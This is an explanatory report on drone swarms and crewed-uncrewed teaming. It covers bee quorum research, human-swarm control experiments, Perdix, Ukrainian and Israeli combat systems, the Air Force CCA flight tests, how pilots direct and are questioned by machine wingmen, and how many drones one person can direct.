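The researchers suspected that scout bees know the choice of site is finished when they respond to a quorum, meaning enough scouts present together at one site. For decades the obvious explanation had been consensus, because by the end nearly all the dances were for one site. But nobody had seen a scout polling the other dancers, and swarms occasionally took off while two groups were still dancing for different sites.

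Researchers took bee swarms to Appledore Island, off Maine, which has almost no trees for bees to nest in, and offered each swarm two identical, excellent nest boxes. The swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both boxes, so they didn't need consensus to leave. They began preparing to fly once 15 or more bees were visible together at one box. Since scouts spend most of their time back at the swarm, about 150 were visiting that box in total.

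In the second experiment, the researchers interfered with the quorum directly by putting five good boxes close together at one site, which spread the visiting scouts among them. They compared this with a single box at another site. Four swarms, each tested with both arrangements, took an average of 442 minutes to take off with five boxes and 196 minutes with one. The sample was small, but all four swarms were slower with five boxes, as the quorum explanation predicts and the consensus explanation does not.

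The method also led to good choices. When offered one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes, nearly all the swarms picked the large one, although scouts never found it first.

A quorum suits machines with short-range sensors because each one has to count only the others it can detect nearby. A low quorum gives a fast decision but may commit the group to the first tolerable site, and in a large group two sites could both reach it. The bees have some protection against such a split because the scouts can use the time before everyone leaves to settle on one site. That time is usually an hour or more, while the bees warm up their flight muscles, and few small drones have enough battery to wait that long.

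### How a person steers a swarm

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), distinguish four ways for a person to influence a swarm. In the photography mission with three hundred drones, the pilot could:

- change a parameter of the rules, such as the distance at which drones repel each other, so that the whole group spreads out
- select some drones on a screen and switch them to a different behaviour
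- steer one drone continuously and let the others follow it
- place virtual beacons on the map, which make any drone that comes near seek the area or avoid it

Beacons are more practical under jamming or in bad terrain than selecting drones, because a pilot can broadcast a beacon signal over an area without knowing where the drones are. A beacon also affects drones that arrive later. Selection suits tasks that require the same drones to carry out several steps in different places.

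Kolling and colleagues compared selection with beacons in an experiment in which 32 participants controlled simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots searching for information. Selection generally worked better and coped better with larger swarms. In open terrain, however, simple swarms with no operator beat the human-controlled ones. People did relatively better among complicated obstacles, where the simple automatic swarms performed less well than in the open. This suggests that the pilot should focus on controlling the drones in the town and let them operate on their own over open fields.

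### Why it can help to wait

Even a correct command can do harm if it comes too soon. Suppose the drones are 50 metres apart and the pilot has ordered them to close up to 10 metres. Each second, they close a tenth of the remaining gap between their present spacing and the ordered one. The pilot then changes her mind and wants 30 metres. If she gives the order at once, the drones slow down as they approach 30 and take 29 seconds to get within a metre of it. If she waits, the old order carries them to about 29 metres in seven seconds, and she can give the new order then. (The example is artificial, but it has the essential feature that the old command was moving the swarm in a useful direction faster than the new one would.)

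Researchers call this neglect benevolence, because the swarm benefits from being left alone for a time. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined it, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, and provided an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene.

Another cause of neglect benevolence is that a swarm may need time to recover from the last command. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment built around this, in which 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres across containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use.

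When a participant ordered a new heading, each robot received it with a random error. To correct these errors, each robot adopted the average direction of itself and the neighbours it could see every two seconds. If a participant ordered another heading before the robots' headings matched, that order introduced new errors. Participants could also switch on spacing rules like Reynolds's separation and cohesion, but the robots estimated their neighbours' headings from their movement, and movements to adjust spacing made those estimates misleading.

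Each participant worked under three conditions: with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Targets found (of 40) | Heading commands | Connectivity (λ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity that determines how fast neighbours reach an average. With a delay, people waited to see what their last command had done. They gave about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. The timing of the spacing rules mattered too. When participants applied them after most of their heading commands, the swarm strayed further from the intended direction. When participants applied them seldom, 74 per cent of heading commands ended with the robots in agreement.

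Walker and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they see "considerable support" for neglect benevolence in these results. The delay improved connectivity but reduced the number of targets found, and neither frequent nor rare use of the spacing rules led to more targets. The delay also made people wait and gave them stale information, so a cleaner test would give everyone a live display and make only some of them wait. The experiment does show that commands in quick succession can make a swarm lose cohesion, though whether this ruins the mission depends on how much the mission needs cohesion.

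Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had people change a swarm from one shape to another and found that they could learn to approximate the best moment to intervene. Displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement could improve people's performance. Most screens show where the drones are, but a pilot deciding when to intervene also needs to see whether the swarm has settled.

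### Perdix: 103 drones from three jets

In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The US Defense Department announced the test in January 2017 and said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that the group adjusted when members dropped out. William Roper, whose office ran the project, said the drones were not following individual pre-programmed plans and likened them to one organism with a shared brain.

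The test showed that fast jets could release a large number of cheap drones, which then flew together in formation. It is less clear whether the drones made decisions collectively, as claimed. The announcement did not describe their rules, the messages they exchanged or how the group behaved when particular drones failed. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether the group made decisions or carried out a well-made plan. The drones also faced no enemy and had no targets to choose, since people had set their tasks. If the description of a "shared brain" is accurate, Perdix would be closer to collaborative autonomy than to a flock of boids.

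### Are today's combat swarms swarms?

Three years after the Perdix announcement, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli still described swarms as not yet operational and the technology as "rather brittle". According to The Straits Times, a drone swarm first went into combat in 2021, when Israel's military sent one over Gaza to find Hamas rocket teams. The article says it is unclear how the drones communicated with one another. It also doesn't make clear whether people or software identified the rocket teams, or which decisions, if any, the drones made among themselves. This may have been the first use of a swarm in combat, but the public description is too thin to establish it. The description would fit equally well if several drones had each searched their own sector and sent video to an analyst.

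More is known about two Ukrainian systems. Pasika ("apiary"), made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, handles communications, navigation and route planning for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots normally fly by hand through a video link. According to The Straits Times, the drones find their own way to an area chosen in advance and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. Because the operator picks every target, while the drones manage their own routes and presumably avoid each other, Pasika combines teamed and coordinated autonomy.

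The evidence that Pasika works is the opinion of one operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, who says it has been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop. This is believable, because drones already circling overhead can attack one after another without each having to fly out first. But the advantage comes from having drones waiting in the air, which doesn't require them to communicate with each other.

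Swarmer, another Ukrainian firm, reportedly had its first combat success in September 2025, when one operator controlled a scout drone and two bombers. The operator found a target with the scout, and the bombers then engaged it automatically. *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Militarnyi blog post by Artem Veselov, attributes more autonomy to the company's Styx system. It says the operator defines the mission and a target area, and the drones divide the scouting and striking roles, react to losses and adjust their routes without a separate command for each decision.

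The two accounts differ on who picks the target. In one, a person finds a tank with the scout and so chooses it, while in the other a person marks an area and may leave the choice of tank to the software. Both could be true of different missions or versions. Either way, the three drones divide work towards a common target, so the system is probably collaborative, with a person in the team. Three drones are too few for a swarm as defined here. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25, which might be enough, but it has published no data on losses, messages or failures, so its tests are weak evidence of how 25 drones would perform under fire.

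A large number of drones attacking together is not necessarily a swarm. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow front, and The Straits Times comments that swarms "may have played a role". Hundreds of pilots working to a shared schedule could also have carried out the strikes. Veselov writes that the Shahed attack drones in Russia's large raids, which people routinely call swarms, generally follow assigned routes. He knows of no public evidence that they renegotiate targets or reorganise after losses, and he concludes that neither side has autonomous swarms at scale.

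Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the mesh networks that let drones share data are hard to enlarge. Boids need no network, since each one only has to perceive its neighbours. If the radio network limits the Ukrainian systems, they must depend on exchanging data, as collaborating machines do.

China's best-known displays of massed drones are light shows, which Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, don't count as swarming. They also write that researchers, especially in China, are starting to build distributed control into physical machines linked by radio, but they name no Chinese system and give no results, so their article can't show how far this work has got. In a military demonstration, a large launch under one soldier's control wouldn't be enough to show swarming, because each drone could be following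 a separate route. Stronger evidence would be footage and data from a run in which the group lost its operator and several drones, and the remaining drones then redivided the targets.

### Does it matter what is inside?

Bates and Quick take the strictest position in this dispute. After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, they report "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". They don't count a hundred drones controlled by a person, or a leader with followers, as a swarm.

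Bates and Quick compare two groups of 500 drones in an imaginary battle. The Blue drones fly scripted formations under one operator, and each attacks whatever enemy is near. The Red drones assess the situation together and assign one drone to each target. If communications with headquarters fail, Red continues to share a picture of the battle over short-range links. Blue can't adapt as a group, wastes several drones on the same target, and has a single point of failure. Bates and Quick argue that because both groups are called swarms, officials who ask industry for a swarm expect a group like Red, but contractors sell them one like Blue.

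This is a good argument for asking what happens when a group loses its leader, whatever the group is called. As a definition it deserves some caution, because Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of distributed software the article recommends to the Pentagon. The definition also requires members to keep a common picture of the situation synchronised. The article likens Red to ants and bees, but Scharre observes that swarms in nature have no such picture. Reynolds's boids would probably not meet the definition either, although they have no leader or central controller. By the definitions used here, Red is an advanced form of collaborative autonomy.

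Haider and Schmidt take the opposing view and define a swarm by what an observer can see. Veselov favours a strict definition but concedes their main point, that drones following synchronised plans without communicating can look much the same from the ground as drones that coordinate in flight.

Some positions fall in between. The Straits Times treats swarming as a matter of degree. Scharre doesn't count large numbers alone as a swarm ("a deluge is not a swarm"), but he accepts groups under a central planner. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also include groups in which one robot leads or acts as a central controller.

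The outward definition is enough for someone who has to shoot at the group in the next minute, but not for a commander deciding whether to depend on one, because two groups that look identical when undisturbed can behave quite differently once the enemy interferes. The commander could test whether a group needs a leader by switching off the operator's link and then the drone that had been receiving the orders. If the remaining drones still covered the district, the group did not need one. Nobody has published results from such a trial for the drones used in Gaza, for Pasika or for Swarmer's groups.

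## What does a pilot decide when the wingman is a machine?

Unlike a swarm, a team has a person in charge. How much that person has to decide depends on how much the machine can work out for itself. An Apache helicopter crew working with a drone has to decide nearly everything.

### From borrowing a camera to giving an order

A NATO standard for drone control, STANAG 4586, sorts such arrangements into five levels of interoperability:

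1. The crew receives the drone's video and data indirectly, for example through a ground station.
2. The crew receives them directly from the drone.
3. The crew also controls the drone's camera or other sensor.
4. The crew also controls the drone's flight, except for launch and landing.
5. The crew controls the whole flight, including launch and landing.

The AH-64E version of the Apache can work at level 4. Suppose drone A is over area 2 and an Apache crew wants to look at the bridge there. At level 2, the crew sees whatever the drone's operator is filming and has to radio the operator for a different view. At level 3, the crew can turn the camera. At level 4, it can also move the drone, usually by setting points on a map for the autopilot to fly through.

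These levels measure how much the crew controls, so a higher level usually means more work for the crew. In the Mitchell Institute's framework, a higher level means the aircraft does more without help. A drone at level 4 on the Apache's scale may need constant attention, while one at level 4 on the Mitchell scale makes most of its own decisions.

Apaches used to fly with crewed OH-58D scout helicopters. When the US Army retired the scouts in 2017, it replaced them with Shadow drones. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, says a scout crew "was not calling me every two seconds" and knew how to manoeuvre. Pilots now get several tablets and data feeds in the cockpit. Baker wants drones that share what they detect and avoid threats without reporting every sighting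 to a helicopter. He said the Army had tested such behaviours, but gave no results.

The Air Force's CCA programme is trying to build that kind of wingman. A CCA receives an instruction and works out how to carry it out. In June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, Anduril's FQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance (the test aircraft's designations start with a Y). It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov. In C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall describes the first aircraft as weapons carriers, with sensors and perhaps electronic warfare to follow in the next batch.

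### One instruction, given two ways

A second Mitchell Institute study, *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022), distinguishes directive control, in which the pilot specifies the action, from descriptive control, in which the pilot states the objective and leaves the method to the aircraft.

Suppose the pilot wants to know whether the convoy has crossed the bridge. A directive order to drone C might be "Turn left to 270 degrees, descend to 2,000 metres and photograph the bridge at 13:10." A descriptive order might be "Find out whether the convoy has crossed the bridge, stay north of the road, and report by 13:15."

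With the directive order, the pilot has already chosen the route, the height, the time and the picture, so C will take the picture even if smoke covers the bridge at 13:10. With the descriptive order, C could look for the convoy on the far side of the river instead. But C could also fly directly over an anti-aircraft gun, if the gun is north of the road and C's data doesn't mark it as a danger. Under descriptive control, the pilot chooses limits instead of actions, and she has to choose them before she knows what C will do.

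Pilots already use both directive and descriptive control with each other. In Penney's example, a flight lead tells an inexperienced wingman to "abort", which means a maximum-effort 180-degree turn with the afterburner on. The same lead might "clear off" a trusted wingman to investigate a possible threat alone, within the rules and the plan they agreed before take-off. Directive control suits a wingman whose judgement the lead doubts, but it tires the lead, who has to keep imagining the view from the other cockpit. Descriptive control suits a trusted wingman or a lead with no attention to spare.

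It can also produce surprises. In one set of industry simulations that Penney describes, autonomous aircraft bunched into a large group on the way to their target, sacrificing those on the outside so that those in the middle would get through. That may be a good solution if only the target matters. A commander who needed the aircraft again the next day might have forbidden the tactic if she had foreseen it.

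Penney also points out that autonomous software is most likely to go wrong, and most needs close direction, in confusing situations, when the pilot has the least attention to give. She recommends that pilots be able to move freely between the two kinds of control. This helps only if the directive order is quick to give. "Abort" is quick because one word stands for a manoeuvre that both pilots have practised. A small set of such words would probably help a pilot in trouble more than detailed control over everything the drone does. Golden Horde's prepared plays followed a similar idea.

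### What happens to an order on its way

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for CCA. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, the pilot used a tablet, a computing module let the F-22 run other companies' software, and matching radios linked the two aircraft. The order about the convoy would go through much the same stages.

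The pilot gives the order through her display, where she selects C, marks the bridge, chooses a task and sets the limit and the deadline. The display turns these choices into data, so C receives only what the display can express. If the menu offers "photograph" but not "find out whether", the descriptive order becomes a directive one before it is sent.

The display also gives the pilot one more thing to look at. Penney argues against strapping a tablet into the cockpit, citing the early Sidewinder missile, whose engineers planned to use a voltmeter to show that it had detected a target. A test pilot, Glenn Tierney, objected that he would have to look away from the target to read the meter, and the engineers replaced it with a tone in the pilot's ears. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* reports that a General Atomics vice-president admitted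 that it is hard to manage a tablet while flying and fighting. A second test with the MQ-20, in February 2026, used a new pilot interface.

The order then crosses the data link. Sending it is harder for an F-22 than for many other aircraft, because its communications are older than the F-35's and it must limit its transmissions to stay hidden. A descriptive order helps because one message can replace a series of headings and heights.

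On board C, the mission autonomy software checks whether the aircraft has the fuel and time for the task. It chooses a route north of the road and a position where the camera can see the bridge, and revises both if smoke gets in the way. The flight control software receives the headings, heights and speeds from the mission software and moves the engine controls and control surfaces. It also keeps the aircraft within safe limits. If the mission software commands a turn tighter than the wings can stand, the flight control software should reject it.

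Finally, C reports back, which may mean that it has received the order, accepted it as possible, or finished the job. If the display shows the same green tick for the first two, the pilot may rely on a photograph that C doesn't have the fuel to take. Penney wants machines to answer as good wingmen do, with an "unable" and a short reason when they can't comply. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, commander of the Air Force's CCA experimental unit, wants the software to explain its actions in "pilot language" after landing, rather than leave the analysis to engineers.

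A command centre can also direct the CCAs. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* describes F-35s and CCAs on a sweep for enemy fighters when a command centre learns that others are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command centre could send the CCAs to protect it and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. The article recommends control by the pilot when a mission needs fast adjustments, and by the command centre when it needs forces concentrated on one objective. This is sensible, but the pilot still needs to know that her wingmen are leaving, or she may fly alone into a fight she planned for three aircraft.

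### Who is responsible for the drone's behaviour?

The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) standardises how the two fit together, so that one company's software can run on another's aircraft. According to Cantwell, General Atomics' aircraft has flown with software from Collins Aerospace, and Anduril's YFQ-44A with Shield AI's Hivemind. Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A, in February 2026, included a mid-flight change to the mission, according to a Shield AI statement reported in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026).

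Because the tactics are separate from the software that keeps the aircraft in the air, the Air Force can improve or replace them without changing that software, so it should not have to prove again that the aircraft flies safely. Shield AI (2026) adds that this preserves competition and lets one program serve several types of aircraft. The company profits from selling software this way, but the flights with two different pairs of companies support its claim that the parts can be combined.

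It is less clear who is responsible for what the combination does. Suppose C crosses to the south side of the road, against orders. The pilot may have left out the limit, or the display may have failed to send it. The mission software may have planned a bad route, or the flight software may have failed to follow a good one. The map may have shown the road in the wrong place. A single company that built the whole system would have to explain every fault except the pilot's and perhaps the map's, but separate suppliers can blame each other.

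A well-defined connection can make such disputes easier to settle. If the aircraft records every request from the mission software and every response from the flight software, investigators can see which program departed from the specification. But both may have followed it. The mission software might plan turns for a lightly loaded aircraft, while the flight software correctly allows only wider turns because C is carrying missiles. Neither program is faulty by itself, but C still ends up south of the road. Golden Horde's first test failed at this kind of connection. The Air Force chose the architecture and buys both programs, so it is probably the only party that can take responsibility for how they work together.

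*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* extends the argument to the data on which a CCA bases its tactical decisions, which it says people must own and understand. It proposes a readiness rating to tell commanders how much risk they accept by relying on the data. In the example, somebody would have to vouch for the map before take-off. Legal responsibility for the use of weapons is a further question.

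Frequent updates complicate how pilots come to trust the software. Jensen hopes that a pilot can fly, criticise the software and get an improved version the next day. But the officials Cantwell quotes expect trust to come from "sets and reps", meaning that pilots repeatedly watch the software do the right thing. They report that pilots at first demanded as much information and detailed control as possible, and asked for less as they gained confidence, especially in simulators.

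These two ambitions conflict, because if the software changes overnight, some of the pilots' earlier practice no longer applies. The Air Force could reduce the problem by running each new version through the same set of simulated missions and telling pilots where its behaviour has changed. Pilots' growing confidence doesn't prove that the software is reliable, and a pilot who asks for less data has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

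### What the flights have shown

The tests have differed a good deal in how much of the team was real.

| Test | Uncrewed aircraft | Real | Simulated | What a person decided | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mugu, 11 December 2025 | Two BQM-177As | Both drones | The F/A-18 leading them and two enemy aircraft | Which patrol areas to defend | US Navy and Shield AI |
| Woomera, December 2025 | One MQ-28 | All the aircraft, the missile and the target drone | Nothing reported | Whether to fire | Press account |
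| Valiant Shield, June–July 2026 | MQ-28, apparently one | Flights with crewed aircraft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Boeing and US Air Force |
| F-22 flight, October 2026 | One YFQ-44A | Both aircraft and the orders | Combat tasks | What the drone should do, in broad terms | US Air Force |
| CCA formation, 26 October 2026 | Several, number not disclosed | Formation flight | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Shield AI |

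The BQM-177A is a target drone that the Navy used as a cheap substitute for a future CCA. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, reports that the virtual F/A-18 directed the two drones to defend patrol areas, and that they responded when the simulated enemies tried to enter. In military simulation, "virtual" normally means that a real person operates a simulated aircraft, so a person in a simulator probably gave the orders. Shield AI (2026) also reports that its software flew two real drones.

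The drones flew the test mission beyond the sight of their remote-control operator, which is harder than flying a pattern overhead. But in the full release, published by Southern Maryland News Net, a Navy official called the test a foundation for autonomous mission planning "in the future", so people presumably planned this mission. The Navy doesn't say whether the drones stopped the intruders. Because their leader was simulated, the test couldn't show whether two fast drones can fly safely close to a crewed fighter.

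In October 2026, a pilot flying a real F-22 directed a YFQ-44A drone. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave the drone high-level directives, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This is the clearest public example of a CCA receiving instructions from a fighter pilot in the air. However, Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. "Defend this area" and "fly to this point" could both count as high-level directives, but the first leaves much more to the machine. A list of the orders, with what the drone did after each, would show how much the pilot had delegated. The pilot also directed only one drone, so the flight shows little about the workload of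 directing several.

Shield AI later claimed this flight and another as successes for Hivemind. According to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, the company said that several CCAs had flown in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time* dates the flight to 26 October and reports that the company did not give the number or type of aircraft. The drones may have divided targets among themselves, which would be collaborative autonomy, or each may have followed an assigned part in a prepared tactic, and formation flying is compatible with either.

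The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, has gone further with weapons. OKDiario's *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat made its first appearance at Farnborough* gives the most detailed account of its missile test at the Woomera range. It reports that a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet detected and tracked a target drone and shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation through an E-7A command aircraft, and fired an AIM-120 missile that destroyed the target. Military Times' *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut* (2026) confirms the shot and the result but not the sequence, so the account of which aircraft did what comes only from OKDiario, a general news site that doesn't identify its source.

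If the sequence is right, permission to shoot came through a third aircraft, not through the pilot who found the target. The fighter supplied the information and the drone chose where to fly. By comparison, the YFQ-44A's "live-fire" test in July 2026 used an inert AIM-120 and a simulated target, according to C4ISRNET. In December, Scanlon reported in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test* that the MQ-28 had also dropped its first bomb at a ground target.

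The MQ-28 then joined Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise in the western Pacific. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* lists F-35s, F-15EXs and electronic warfare aircraft among those the drone flew alongside. Before the exercise, Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* said it would fly offensive and defensive missions against aircraft, with a human "in the loop for all critical decisions". Neither account includes the orders that pilots gave or how the drone responded. Boeing, which sells the aircraft, concluded that it is "combat capable", but the exercise supports a smaller claim, that the drone could deploy to a distant base and fly in the same airspace as many crewed aircraft.

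The Air Force's own CCAs took part in a similar exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that YFQ-44As flew with crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios, but much of the exercise involved refuelling, loading inert missiles and launching again.

On 3 December 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, a larger test that was about to begin. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, expected it to be the first time that CCAs joined older and newer fighters in a combined attack. He wanted to learn whether pilots would trust the drones and whether the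 radio and the target-designation button worked properly.

Kendall described more dramatic results from simulators, where he said pilots with CCAs are "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters. Simulators allow many more trials than flights do, and let pilots practise against threats that no exercise could safely provide. But a simulated drone interprets orders, keeps its link and recognises targets only as well as its programmers assume, and Kendall gave no figures for how the results change under less favourable assumptions. The published accounts of flights so far don't fill that gap, because none includes a success rate.

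### Do the machines share the goal?

Most of these groups meet the working definition of teamed autonomy, because a person set the goal and the machines filled roles. Joint commitment is a stricter test, because it includes a duty to inform the other members of the group.

Suppose the patrol areas that drones defended for the Navy protected a ship behind them. If intruders flew round the areas, a drone whose memory held only its role would stay where it was, because nothing had entered its area and it was meeting every measure in its memory. A drone whose memory also held the goal of protecting the ship could compare the intruders' course with the ship's position, then warn the pilot or propose to move.

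None of the published accounts describes a drone doing either, so the evidence supports roles but not a shared goal. Roles may be enough for a weapons carrier, but they leave the pilot alone to notice when a plan no longer makes sense, which Baker's scout crews could do for themselves. A pilot who thinks of the drone as a teammate like those crews may wait for a warning it can't give.

The Navy could test this with its existing set-up. It would only need to send the simulated enemies around the patrol areas instead of into them, without telling the leader beforehand, and record whether the drones reported the threat to the ship.

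### Should a wingman question an order?

A drone that only follows orders is easier to predict, which matters to other crews as well as to the pilot commanding it. In a large attack, as Cantwell reports, every crew has to trust the drones to stay in their assigned airspace and keep their distance. A drone that didn't follow an order to hold its altitude would endanger people who had never commanded it. When a drone only follows orders, it is also easier to trace a bad result to the person or program that caused it.

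The drone may be wrong when it disagrees with the pilot. Penney quotes a warning from the Air Force's AI research partnership with MIT that many machine-learning algorithms "fail catastrophically" when conditions differ from their training. Such software could object with the most confidence when it is least reliable. Jensen's unit treats mission autonomy like a student pilot, who must first learn to hold position and avoid traffic. On this view, a drone should prove its competence before its objections count, and the Air Force seems to agree for now. NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots* reports that the aircraft will start under pilots' supervision and gradually take on more independent roles.

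But a wingman may have information that the pilot lacks, and that information is wasted if the wingman never questions an order. Drone C, for example, may be 50 kilometres ahead of the pilot and have detected a missile launcher that she can't see. If she orders it past the launcher and it obeys without warning her, she loses the drone. Penney therefore wants drones to do more than acknowledge orders. Human wingmen suggest changes of plan and reject orders they can't carry out, although the lead can override them. They sometimes give the lead an order, such as "break right, flare", when an enemy aircraft is getting into position to shoot.

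People do accept orders from machines in narrow cases. An airliner's collision-avoidance system issues instructions to climb or descend, and airlines train pilots to follow them immediately. That system has one job and uses a few standard instructions, so it is much easier to test than a machine wingman that recommends tactics.

Objections help only if they are right often enough. Suppose that each objection loses 1 point in time and attention, that a mistaken order loses 20, and that the pilot always corrects the mistake if C points it out. C should then object if the chance that the order is mistaken is above 5 per cent, according to the rule that Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots used for messages. If C detects the launcher and the real chance is 50 per cent, objecting saves 10 points on average and loses 1. But suppose C estimates the chance at 10 per cent whenever its data differ from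 the pilot's, and the real chance is 2 per cent. It would object every time, losing 1 point to save an average of 0.4, and a pilot with several such drones would soon stop listening to them.

Whether drone C should act as a strict subordinate or more like a peer also depends on how much time each order allows. A three-second discussion could be fatal after "abort", so C should carry out that order immediately and explain any disagreement afterwards. If C has ten minutes to reach the bridge and photograph it, the same discussion does little harm, and C has time to reply "unable, missile launcher on the route".

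The pilot and C also need to agree before take-off what happens if C objects and gets no reply. Human teams make such agreements, which Penney calls "contracts", for when communications are lost, and sometimes switch to an alternative plan that relies on exact timing. For the flight to the bridge, the contract might be that C waits outside the launcher's range for two minutes and then flies home.

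## How many machines can one person direct?

Drone C may get no reply simply because the pilot is busy with A and B. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct without their performance dropping, and a simple formula gives a first estimate. Suppose a drone can work alone for NT seconds (its neglect time) and then needs IT seconds of the pilot's attention (interaction time). Once the pilot has dealt with A, she has NT seconds before it needs her again, enough to deal with NT/IT other drones. Counting A as well,

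fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If each drone can operate alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, this gives 60/15 + 1 = 5. The pilot attends to all five drones in 75 seconds, and drone A needs her again just as she finishes with the fifth.

In practice, a drone may have to wait while the pilot notices its alert, finds it on her display and works out what it has been doing. If that takes 15 seconds per drone, each visit takes 30 seconds instead of 15, and fan-out falls to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. She could direct five drones again if her display removed the wait, or if the drones could work alone for two minutes.

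*FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for directing drones, used measured times to choose its group sizes. In trial runs, each drone needed a person about once every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the situation. If every interaction had taken that long, one person could have handled about seven drones, but take-offs and route changes took different amounts of time. The study itself used groups of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

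Earlier experiments found similarly low numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes the original fan-out study, in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, and notes that this number probably depends on the task. In *Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue experiment, fan-out was 1.66 with a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 with one that could. This corresponds to people spending about 60 per cent of their time on a robot that couldn't plan and 43 per cent on one that could.

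### When several drones need help at once

The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time and in a regular order. A pilot with five drones has no time to spare, so if drone C needs her attention for 40 seconds instead of 15, the other four each wait an extra 25 seconds. If jamming affects all five at once, the last one waits a minute and, at 30 metres per second, travels 1.8 km before she attends to it.

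An average can hide such queues. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, used runs with a single robot to estimate that ten robots would occupy one operator for 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In the most demanding task, a robot needed help for about 3 per cent of its running time. If the ten robots failed independently, two or more would need help at once less than 4 per cent of the time. But drones on one mission fly in the same weather, near the same jammers and often with the same software, so they will tend to fail at the same time.

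Drones that depend on each other can also delay each other. If B and C have to photograph opposite sides of a building at the same moment, and B stops to wait for the pilot, C has to wait too. The pilot may also need to check each order against what the other drones are doing. If every additional drone adds 2 seconds to each interaction, she can direct at most three, because with four, each interaction takes 21 seconds, and 60/21 + 1 is a little less than four.

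*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, argues that these dependencies become more complex as the number and variety of members grow, and that one error can spread through the group and get worse. The formula therefore suits coordinated autonomy best, because a planner has already separated the machines' tasks.

### One order for a hundred robots

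A person can direct far more machines by giving orders to a whole group. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), an interview, Scharre said that one person can handle only a single-digit number of individual vehicles, much as an Army fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not 20. If the person gives one task to a whole swarm, he said, its size is "basically limitless". Five groups of 20 drones need no more orders than five single drones, so with the same 60 and 15 seconds the formula would give 100 drones.

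This holds only while nobody has to attend to individual drones. If each of the 100 drones needs 40 seconds of individual help once an hour, the pilot has 4,000 seconds of work to do in every 3,600-second hour.

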